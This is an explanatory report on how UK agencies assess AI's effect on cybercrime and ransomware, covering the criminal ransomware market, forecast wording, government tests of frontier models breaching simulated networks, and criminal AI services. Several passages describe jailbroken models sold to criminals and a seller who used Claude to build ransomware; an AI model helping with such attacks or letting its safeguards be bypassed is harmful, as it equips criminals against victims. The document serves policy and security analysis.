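# The UK National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre on AI, cybercrime and ransomware

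## What do the two agencies do, and how does the ransomware business work?

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads UK law enforcement against serious and organised crime. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises on defence. Since January 2024, both have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) helps cybercriminals. Much of the warning concerns ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Ransomware was already a large business with its own suppliers and going rates before criminals began using AI, and the agencies' statements about AI describe how that business is changing.

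### Investigators and advisers

The NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit (NCCU) leads and coordinates the national response to cybercrime, alongside the City of London Police, local forces and regional organised crime units. William Lyne, the agency's Head of Cyber Intelligence, described this arrangement in an undated interview with Cybersecurity Magazine. The unit concentrates on what police call cyber-dependent crime, which a person can commit only with a computer. Ransomware is the main example. Fraud, by contrast, is far older than the internet, though computers let fraudsters reach more people at less cost.

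Russian-speaking criminals carry out most of the high-profile ransomware attacks on the UK, often from countries that will not cooperate with British police. In the foreword to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper by the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, the NCA's James Babbage wrote that investigating an individual attack "will rarely be productive in itself". The NCCU therefore goes after services that many attackers share. The National Crime Agency's *Cybercrime* page lists five areas of this work: infrastructure, financial services, initial access and compromise, marketplaces and forums, and UK victims.

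In practice that has meant sanctions, such as those the UK and US imposed in February 2023 on seven Russians linked to the Conti and Trickbot groups. It has also meant closing criminal sites, including Genesis Market, which sold the personal data of millions of people. The NCA can still arrest suspects who live in Britain, and in July 2025 it arrested four people there over attacks on the retailers M&S, Co-op and Harrods.

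The NCSC publishes threat assessments and guidance but does not make arrests. It also backs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that helps organisations guard against the most common attacks. In the NCSC's foreword to the 2023 paper, Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, wrote that organisations following its guidance would interrupt most ransomware attacks. Richard Horne is now chief executive, according to the NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026), a chapter of the review that marks the centre's tenth year. Martin (2026), in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*, reported in December that Jonathon Ellison will take over as the NCSC's Director of Operations.

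### Who speaks for the NCA

A handful of officials make most of the NCA's public remarks on AI and cybercrime, and not all of them work in the NCCU. The most prominent is Babbage, who spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ and was the first commander of the National Cyber Force, which runs Britain's offensive cyber operations. He joined the NCA in June 2023 to lead the operational response to all serious and organised crime, including cybercrime, according to the agency's *Director General (Threats)* biography.

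Babbage appears to have left that post. The National Crime Agency's *NCA Senior leadership structure* (2025), from November, lists him as Director General for the National Economic Crime Centre and Threat Leadership. The agency's *NCA Senior leadership structure* (2026), from April, gives the threats command to Steve Rodhouse and does not list Babbage. Martin (2026), in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, still described Babbage in September as the current director general for threats, but the April chart is better evidence because the agency's *Our leadership* page still presented it as current in late November 2026.

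Deputy Director Paul Foster heads the NCCU. The agency's cybercrime page still named him in mid-2026, though the April chart lists the post without a name. Lyne's position is harder to confirm because his interview looks back on the agency's operations of 2024, and the chart doesn't cover posts below deputy director. Graeme Biggar, the Director General, leads the NCA. He launched the 2026 edition of the National Strategic Assessment, the agency's yearly public report on serious and organised crime.

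### The planned National Police Service

The NCA may not exist as a separate body for much longer. In a January 2026 White Paper, the UK government said it would establish a National Police Service, which would eventually handle all national policing. The College of Policing's *Our response to government's police reform proposals* (2026) says the new service would absorb the NCA, Counter Terrorism Policing and the College itself, which is the professional body for the police. *Police Reform at a Glance*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, treats the plan as another step in a long centralisation of work on organised crime. Earlier steps created the National Criminal Intelligence Service in 1992, the Serious Organised Crime Agency in 2006 and the NCA in 2013.

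Biggar supports the merger. In a speech the National Crime Agency published as *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026* (2026), he argued that new threats were emerging between the NCA, counter-terrorism police, regional units and local forces, and that a single national body would spot them more easily. He wants the new service to keep the NCA's legal power to task police forces, its intercept capability and its intelligence assessment function.

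The timetable is not firm. McNicholls Vale (2026), in *North Wales Police fear identity loss in UK national police overhaul*, gave 2027 as the year the service would begin. Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister, but the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Home Affairs Committee on 15 September (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the case for reform had not changed and that the service would "ultimately" take over national-level crime. The Home Office repeated the plan on 18 November in *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026). Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, described fierce resistance to the wider programme and no prospect yet of the legislation it needs, though the resistance he described is mainly to merging the 43 local forces of England and Wales.

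### How an attack runs

According to the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, most ransomware criminals gain access to as many networks as they can, then pick out the victims worth extorting. A few groups favour a particular sector, as Vice Society did with education, but targeting one organisation from the start pays badly, partly because few victims pay.

Criminals usually start by gaining access to a victim's systems. They scan the internet for business equipment with known flaws that the owner has not patched, or they try common and default passwords. They also buy passwords that other criminals have collected with "stealers", malware that copies login details from a victim's web browser. Stealers spread through phishing emails and malicious downloads. Little of this takes great skill. Once a supplier patches an important flaw, a working way to exploit it usually appears on criminal forums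 within a week, and many organisations take longer to install the patch. Microsoft issued one set of fixes for its Exchange email servers in February 2023, and from June onwards about a tenth of the servers in one worldwide count still lacked them.

Criminals then research the target. They check that the access works and that the network belongs to a business, estimate how many machines and users it has, and look up what the company is worth in sources such as Companies House, the UK's public company register.

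The attacker then moves from the first machine through the rest of the network. Much of the software used for this stage is legitimate. Cobalt Strike, the most popular tool in 2023, is designed for security teams to rehearse attacks on their own systems. Criminals also use free trials of remote-management programs. Defenders cannot simply ban such tools, because their own staff need them.

Next the attacker steals sensitive data and runs the ransomware, which encrypts files and usually deletes local backups to make recovery harder. Not every attack includes both theft and encryption. Some groups encrypt the systems of manufacturers or logistics firms, which cannot operate without them, but only steal data from law firms or healthcare providers, for which privacy matters more. Many victims do not know anyone is in their network until this late stage.

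The attackers then demand payment, typically with a short deadline and a threat to publish the data on a "leak site". The National Crime Agency lists newer forms of pressure, such as making stolen data searchable online or threatening to knock the victim's website offline with a flood of traffic. Criminals also remind victims that they face fines under data protection law. Attackers using the LockBit ransomware tried this on Royal Mail, but paying would not have removed the risk of a fine, because a company can be liable for failing to protect data whether or not anyone publishes it. Victims who pay do so in cryptocurrency, which laundering services split into small transactions across several exchanges before it is turned into cash.

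### Skills for hire

One group can carry out every stage itself. Conti largely did, paying its operators a salary plus commission. The most common arrangement in 2023, however, was ransomware-as-a-service, in which a group builds the ransomware and runs a web portal for its customers, called affiliates. An affiliate can use the portal to generate a new copy of the software with its own encryption keys, negotiate with victims and post stolen data to the group's leak site. The affiliate gains access to the victim's network and conducts the attack, and the two sides share the ransom.

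A ransomware group may not know which of its affiliates carried out an attack. LockBit denied responsibility for the Royal Mail attack until it worked out which affiliate had done it. UK law also distinguishes between the developer and the affiliate. Writing and selling ransomware is an offence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, while using it is an offence under section 3 or 3ZA.

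Around this partnership there is a market in parts. "Initial access brokers" buy stolen logins in bulk or scan for weak systems themselves, test what they find and resell the best of it. Other sellers disguise malware so that antivirus software misses it, distribute phishing emails or launder the proceeds. The NCSC and National Crime Agency reported these prices:

| What a criminal could buy in 2023 | Typical cost |
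|---|---|
| Stealer malware | Hundreds to thousands of US dollars a month |
| Stolen login details | Under $100 for most services |
| Tested access to a company's network | Thousands of dollars, depending on the victim |
| Source code for the Dharma ransomware | As little as $2,000 |
| Ransomware-as-a-service | A share of the ransom, until shortly before about 45%, and falling as groups competed |

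In the Cybersecurity Magazine interview, Lyne concluded from this that ransomware is "a symptom or product" of the wider criminal market, and only the latest and most acute threat to come out of it. His evidence is that other crimes draw on the same supplies. A sophisticated email fraud against a business, for example, often uses similar tools and steps to a ransomware attack. This view is also why the NCA puts less weight on any single brand. DarkSide, the ransomware used in the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, collapsed after law enforcement seized the affiliate's cryptocurrency, but affiliates can switch to another service when one fails. The NCA has still pursued big brands, including LockBit, when it could.

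The market had also lowered the barriers to entry, meaning the skill, money, language and contacts a person needs to commit a given crime. Babbage's 2023 foreword attributed this to specialisation, especially ransomware-as-a-service, and to the spread of easy-to-use tools, marketplaces and forums. Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, wrote in the same paper that criminals no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing. The paper does not mention AI. It came out about nine months after ChatGPT launched, but the trade it describes is older than ChatGPT. The Colonial Pipeline attack took place in 2021, and Conti was running short of money for wages by early 2022.

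People who bought ready-made ransomware code could start cheaply, but they tended to have little skill and few connections, and they seldom won large ransoms from big companies. Affiliates of the service groups kept a larger share because they brought more skill and did more of the work. Even in a successful gang, the money was concentrated at the top. A cryptocurrency wallet linked to Conti's leader held about $95 million when he left, while those who stayed could not pay the staff. Writing ransomware was not the main difficulty, so a chatbot that writes it saves a newcomer perhaps $2,000. AI that helped criminals get into a large network and move through it would be worth far more to them.

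### What "likely" means

Both agencies write their assessments in a fixed vocabulary of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale, which officials call the probability yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
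| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Each term has a set range so that readers do not interpret it differently. "Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, since it means slightly less likely than not. On its cybercrime page, for example, the NCA judges it "highly likely" that, in most instances, the Russian state's links with prominent Russian-language groups go no further than tolerating what they do. On the yardstick, that means a 10% to 20% chance that the judgement is wrong.

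A separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence describes how well supported a judgement is, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. An analyst can therefore judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Neither scale measures how large a change will be, so an "almost certain" increase in attacks could still be small.

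The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) tells government analysts, in its common standards, to use the yardstick and to explain any other wording they use. Officials writing in their own names are often less careful. Babbage, for example, wrote in 2023 that specialisation "has lowered barriers to entry" without giving a probability or a confidence rating.

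## What did the NCSC forecast about AI, and what did the NCA add?

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how attackers would use AI over the next two years. The NCA gave its own view in the accompanying press release. The forecast covers AI as a tool for attacking computer systems and leaves out attacks on AI systems themselves. It assumes no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period. The NCSC advised keeping this assumption under review, because a breakthrough could have a large effect on malware and the exploitation of newly found software flaws.

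### The judgements of January 2024

The NCSC's broadest judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. It expected the increase to come from improvements to attackers' existing methods. It also stated as fact that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree.

The NCSC was most confident about how AI would affect the beginning and end of an attack. AI would almost certainly make reconnaissance (researching a target) and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information) more effective and harder to detect. Generative AI could already write lure documents without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away, and the NCSC thought this use was highly likely to grow. AI would also almost certainly make data theft more damaging, because attackers could search stolen data faster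 for whatever was valuable and train their own models on it.

The NCSC was more cautious about the technical work in between, such as writing malware, finding flaws in software and moving from one machine to others (lateral movement). It said AI was likely to make existing techniques more efficient, but attackers would still depend on human expertise. It thought more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025 and would highly likely be limited to those with good training data, money, and skill in both AI and hacking.

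The NCSC said that AI could generate malware that evades current security filters, but only if the model was trained on good examples of exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model. More generally, it also saw a realistic possibility that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

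The NCSC reasoned that phishing provides much of the initial access ransomware criminals need and that AI improves phishing, especially for novices. It concluded that AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat. On the probability yardstick, "likely" is two steps below "almost certainly", the term the NCSC used for cyber attacks in general. The word "contribute" also does not indicate how large the effect would be.

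The NCSC said the time between the release of a security fix and the first attacks on unpatched systems was already shrinking, and that AI was highly likely to add to the problem by helping attackers find those systems. It expected defenders' own use of AI to offset some of the threat, but said more work was needed to know how much.

### Who would gain, and at which stage

The NCSC summarised its view of "uplift", its word for the improvement in an attacker's capability that comes from AI, in a table:

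| Stage of attack | Novices (opportunistic criminals, hacktivists, less-skilled hackers for hire) | Organised crime groups, capable states and companies that sell to states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Significant (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools, meaning malware and exploits | Moderate (from low base) | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
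| Lateral movement | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Stealing data (exfiltration) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale rises from minimal uplift to moderate uplift, then "uplift", then significant uplift, so "uplift" on its own is a higher rating than "moderate uplift". The ratings measure improvement, not final ability. A novice whose phishing improves significantly may still be much worse at it than an organised gang.

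The row on lateral movement matters most for ransomware, because large ransoms depend on spreading through large networks. The NCSC expected AI to give novices no help with this and organised gangs very little. It did forecast that AI would help criminals steal more passwords and choose victims better, which would benefit the brokers who sell access at least as much as the people who carry out the attacks.

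In the table's row on tools, novices get moderate uplift in malware and exploits, more than organised crime groups do. This does not fit paragraph 6, where the NCSC wrote that any limited uplift in this area would highly likely be confined to attackers who were already capable. The phrase "from low base" may explain the difference, since someone who could write no malware at all improves by getting a crude program to work, while paragraph 6 may concern only malware that would trouble a defender. Or the table may count tools novices would buy, because the NCSC expected organised groups to pass AI-enabled tools on to them. The NCSC offered neither explanation. The table therefore doesn't show whether AI would let beginners make serious malware, and the text suggests that it would not in the near term.

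### Babbage's claim and Cameron's

James Babbage, then the NCA's Director General (Threats), went further in the press release that the NCSC issued with the forecast. "AI services lower barriers to entry, increasing the number of cyber criminals," he said. He added that AI would increase the scale, speed and effectiveness of existing attack methods, and that fraud and child sexual abuse were also particularly likely to be affected. The NCA also said in the release that criminals had begun to offer one another generative AI as a paid service. It said no other kind of cybercrime was likely to replace ransomware in 2024, because ransomware was profitable and had an established business model.

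The NCSC's Lindy Cameron called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", meaning that it enhanced existing threats such as ransomware but would not transform the overall risk in the near term.

The two officials agreed on most of this. Babbage also spoke of existing methods, and he called a rise in the ransomware threat "likely", as the NCSC's analysts had. The NCSC's own press release dropped "likely" and stated that easier access and better targeting "will contribute" to the ransomware threat. The analysts had applied "almost certainly" to cyber attacks in general, and the press release extended it to ransomware.

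Babbage differed from the NCSC on the number of criminals. The NCSC forecast that novices would break into more devices and accounts, but the same number of people could do that by working faster. Babbage said that more people would become criminals or were already doing so (his wording allows either). The two claims differ in substance as well as certainty. Lower barriers would lead to more criminals only if AI supplies the skills whose absence had kept people out. That is plausible for someone whose English was too poor for phishing, but less so for someone who could not find their way around a company's network. The NCA investigates cybercriminals and is better placed than the NCSC to estimate how many there are, but the release contained no figure. The two statements are compatible, but neither agency gave evidence that day for Babbage's claim about the number of criminals.

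Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, thought that even the NCSC had overestimated the effect. In Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*, he argued that crime groups had used various forms of AI for years and that ransomware was already an efficient industry. He said language models could write phishing emails and primitive malware, but could not launder ransoms or set up servers that withstand attempts to shut them down. This last argument is a better reply to Babbage than to the NCSC, because a newcomer needs every part of the business to work. But newcomers could already pay specialists to launder money for them, which weakens the argument.

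### The revised forecast of May 2025

In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "primarily" help with social engineering. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, it judged instead that the most significant development would highly likely come from using AI to help find and exploit flaws in systems. It said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. It also judged that skilled attackers would highly likely get better at finding "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists yet.

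The NCSC forecast that there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that did not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged or stayed as they were.

The NCSC's view of criminals changed less. It expected most to use or adapt AI models that anyone could buy or download. Skilled criminals were highly likely to look for ways around the safeguards on those models and sell the resulting tools to others. Novices would still improve only from a low base, mainly at opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The NCSC made no separate forecast for ransomware this time.

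Two other changes in the NCSC's forecast became important later. The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. It also dropped its assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and said instead that "technical surprise is likely".

### Frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, the institute reported, a newer version of the model was finishing it in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed a second exercise that no model had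 previously solved.

Ministers wrote to business leaders about such models in April, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The NCSC's Richard Horne held a view similar to Cameron's but expressed it more urgently. In a blog post quoted by The Record, he expected AI to expose organisations that had neglected their security, and thought that models able to find flaws in code could ultimately be good for defenders. A week after the ministers' letter, he told Sky News that the new models were "warning shots". *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were finding more weaknesses but no new kinds of attack.

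On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a lecture the same month in which Horne said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

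In November, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026) extended the agency's forecasts to 2028. The same month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (reported in Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). This forecast about ransomware is stronger and more precise than the 2024 one, although a single attack would make it true.

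Cameron had used the word "evolutionary", but on 1 December the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The Zero Energy test

The NCSC was responding to results that the AI Security Institute published the same day. The institute had tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and use a route through a well-designed network in which nobody had planted one. The institute's earlier networks had all contained a planted route.

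GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

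The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
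- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models less to search, though it also gave them fewer ways in.

The test therefore can't show whether the models would escape detection in a real company or do lasting damage there. But the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

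### Did the assumption of 2024 hold?

The assumption of no breakthrough covered the two years to January 2026, which ended more than nine months before the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The assumption seems to have held for that period, since no publicly released model completed even The Last Ones before April 2026. However, progress was already fast by then. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

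Whether the assumption would hold today depends partly on how transformative AI is defined. The NCSC defined it by its impact on society and gave artificial general intelligence as an example, and no hacking test can establish that. It is easier to check the practical reason for the assumption, which was that the NCSC expected human expertise to remain the bottleneck in developing exploits and moving through networks. In Zero Energy the Astra models did this work without human help, and the institute said they carried out original security research along the way. The 2024 table's rows on tools and lateral movement are therefore out of date as a guide to what AI can do. The setup error makes the test more relevant to lateral movement, where the NCSC had expected AI to help least, because the models started with a foothold and had to work through the network from there.

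The 2025 forecast is harder to judge because its period has not ended. The NCSC thought a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would have to stay involved. The Astra results have badly weakened that reason. Zero Energy was not quite such an attack, though, as the models did not have to break in from outside or evade anyone. Even if one happened by 2027, it would not by itself prove the NCSC wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

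The NCSC did not treat the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet standards such as Cyber Essentials. "Possible" is not a term on the probability yardstick, so the phrase is hard to convert into a number. The NCSC added that such attacks would likely be detectable. It also told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date, a warning that also applies to its own May 2025 forecast.

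Criminals can't simply buy what the institute tested. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets customers who want fewer restrictions. The NCSC expects that protection to be temporary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail the best models by about four to six months, and the NCSC thinks they will likely reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. A criminal who buys access to a company's network still needs the skill to move through it. In Zero Energy, where nobody was defending the network, GPT-6.2 Astra could do this for a median of $168.

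## What has the NCA said about AI tools sold to criminals?

According to NCA analysis in an NCSC press release from January 2024, criminals had already started to develop their own generative AI and to offer "GenAI-as-a-service" to anyone willing to pay. Buying such a service would be the simplest way for criminals who lack technical skill to benefit from AI. The NCSC's own assessment, published the same day, only forecast that criminal groups would sell such tools.

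The press release likened the trade to ransomware-as-a-service, but the sellers earn money differently. A ransomware developer usually takes a share of the ransom and so earns nothing if the attack fails, while someone who sells a chatbot subscription gets paid whether or not it helps the customer.

The NCA named no product, seller or price in January 2024 and published no evidence for its claim. It does not appear to have provided any of these since. Its National Cyber Crime Unit also does not appear to have commented publicly on jailbroken models, or on WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that sellers began advertising to criminals in July 2023. The agency may well hold intelligence that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot use it to check the claim.

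### From "likely" to "highly likely"

The NCA returned to the subject in its two most recent yearly assessments. Its *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* judged it "likely" that criminal service providers would increasingly give other criminals access to the most advanced technologies, though that sentence does not mention AI. The assessment also said that serious and organised criminals had not yet adopted generative AI widely, and that for now it amplified existing risks rather than creating new ones.

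The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) is more specific, judging it "highly likely" that crime-as-a-service providers would increasingly let low-skilled offenders use advanced technologies such as AI. This is one step higher on the probability yardstick than the earlier forecast. The change in wording does not show how much the market grew in between, because the two forecasts cover different things and the 2026 one is part of a five-year outlook.

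In the same document the National Crime Agency stated, without giving a probability, that accessible AI tools were already lowering barriers to entry for people with little technical expertise. It did not say whether those people buy tools from other criminals or use ordinary chatbots. It twice listed what criminals buy online, including ransomware, stolen passwords, phishing kits, tools for intercepting one-time passcodes, and tutorials, but neither list includes an AI tool. In January 2024 the NCA had described the sale of AI to criminals as under way, but two years later its clearest statement on the subject was a forecast.

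### Four products under one name

"GenAI-as-a-service" could refer to at least four different products:

- **A model for crime.** Someone builds a model for criminals or, more realistically, takes a free one and trains it further on criminal material.
- **Access to a jailbroken mainstream model.** Jailbreaking means arranging requests so that a model answers questions its developer trained it to refuse. The seller hides the workaround behind a website or chat account, and the customer only has to type.
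- **Malware written with an ordinary model.** The buyer receives a finished program and may never learn that AI helped to write it.
- **A fraud on the buyer.** The seller takes the money and supplies something that does not work or does not exist.

How criminals get AI tools affects which police methods work against them. The NCA says that in 2024 it secretly took over digitaldistress.su, a site that sold attacks to knock websites offline, and ran a copy that recorded customers' details. The same method could work against a site that resells jailbroken access, but it would not identify a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home or asks an ordinary chatbot for help with code.

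Some of these products were on sale before the NCA made its claim. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious AI services, collected 25 listings from nine criminal marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023. WormGPT cost €109 a month and FraudGPT €90 a month, while WolfGPT cost $150 and Evil-GPT $10. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used models without safeguards. The study also obtained source code from several services, and in three cases it contained jailbreak prompts. Sellers mainly promoted their tools for writing code. Of 45 sample requests that the study took from screenshots, 35 asked for malicious code and ten for phishing emails or websites. The NCSC, by contrast, expected AI to help novices most with phishing.

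*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that the 212 services in the study relied on only eight underlying AI services. Much of the apparent variety was therefore branding. In tests from 2023, the tools could produce basic attack code, but the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since.

In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on criminal forums, generally by people pretending to resell access to Anthropic's Claude. There is also an active trade in real accounts on mainstream chatbots, partly because users keep reaching their usage limits. Buyers of these accounts get the same model, with the same safeguards, as any other customer.

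### Does training data limit these tools?

The NCSC qualified the NCA's claim in the same press release, writing that the quantity and quality of training data would limit how effective generative AI models could be.

Hughes and colleagues think that essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the money or knowledge to develop a leading model. A criminal can adapt a free model, but would need many good examples of malware to make it much better at writing malware. In 2024 the NCSC thought that perhaps only the most capable states had collected enough.

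The caveat applies much less to a jailbroken mainstream model. The developer has already trained it on vast amounts of text and code, so the criminal needs no data, only a way past the safeguards. In 2024, people claiming to have built one much-publicised criminal chatbot wrote on a forum that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, freely available model from 2021, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

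For most forum users, the safeguards have been the bigger obstacle. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days, although many found the Chinese model DeepSeek less restrictive. Some turned to open models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot update the copy. But these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to use AI for crime at scale.

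In 2023 a forum seller offered to make fake nude images of any woman for $1 each. Customers pay for such a service only if they can't easily get the images from a public model, so changes in the price could indicate how well some safeguards are holding.

The protection may not last. If open-weight models catch up in hacking ability during 2027, as the NCSC expects, criminals will have less reason to prefer a mainstream model that might refuse them.

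### What forum users make of the tools

Hughes and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether criminal AI tools help beginners. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Broad search words such as "model" and "prompt" brought in many irrelevant threads. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

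The researchers found plenty of interest in "Dark AI", their term for chatbots that sellers advertise as jailbroken or trained for crime, but very little sign that these tools worked. In most posts, people asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the tools' code was unusable unless an expert corrected it. The researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners successfully using the tools to learn or to write working programs. Discussion of the tools declined from early 2024. Even WormGPT, one of the best known, never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time.

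Beginners were better off using the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. Experienced programmers saved time with AI, but mostly on general coding, which ordinary chatbots will help with even if they aren't jailbroken.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it.

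The forums may understate the value of AI tools, because criminals who profit from AI have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that anyone selling a working method would want to advertise it, and that forum users did discuss their successes with AI in areas such as spam websites and social media bots. This is persuasive for cheap tools sold openly, but less so for organised crime groups, which the study leaves out and which are the NCA's main concern. Still, the NCA's 2026 forecast is about low-skilled offenders, and many of them start on these forums.

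*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a November study of fraud discussions on the dark web forum Dread, suggests the same. The study divided fraud into six stages and found that 62% of the AI-related content was in a single hacking community. The stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only eight AI-related events, out of more than 1,000. In the community where people build their skills, posts about AI attracted about as much engagement as other posts, which suggests that users there now treat it as routine. But these counts measure discussion of AI rather than its use, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails may not mention it.

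### A British seller of AI-written ransomware

The best public evidence for the NCA's view that AI lowers barriers comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case of AI-generated ransomware under the heading "No-code malware". The seller, whom Anthropic codenamed GTG-5004, was based in the UK. According to The Hacker News (2025), this person used Claude to develop, market and distribute several variants of ransomware, and sold them for $400 to $1,200 on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled.

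The kits could encrypt files, evade security software and make recovery harder. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* noted that the seller apparently could not code without AI. If so, AI had enabled someone who could not program to supply ransomware, which is close to what Babbage had described.

The effect on the seller's customers is less clear. They bought ransomware rather than AI, and criminals could already buy ransomware. The kits were priced below the source code for the older Dharma ransomware, which had been on sale for about $2,000, but a buyer still had to break into a company's network and move through it. The asking price also doesn't show how many people bought the kits or whether anyone used them successfully.

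The case seems to conflict with the Cambridge study, which found no serious malware for sale with AI built in and only fairly trivial products advertised as AI-written. The likely explanation is that Anthropic could see what the seller asked Claude to do, while forum researchers see only what sellers choose to reveal. Experienced forum users often mock AI-written malware, which gives sellers a reason to hide its origin, so forum studies probably undercount this kind of product. Anthropic's evidence is also incomplete, because the company can investigate only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish.

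In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) described further cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. It considered AI-written exploits a danger, but thought the greater risk was that attackers could work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack.

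The NCA has been more restrained about AI-generated malware. Its 2026 assessment covers the year in which Anthropic exposed the British seller, but the agency reported only "incremental improvements" in the malware's abilities.

### The proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce

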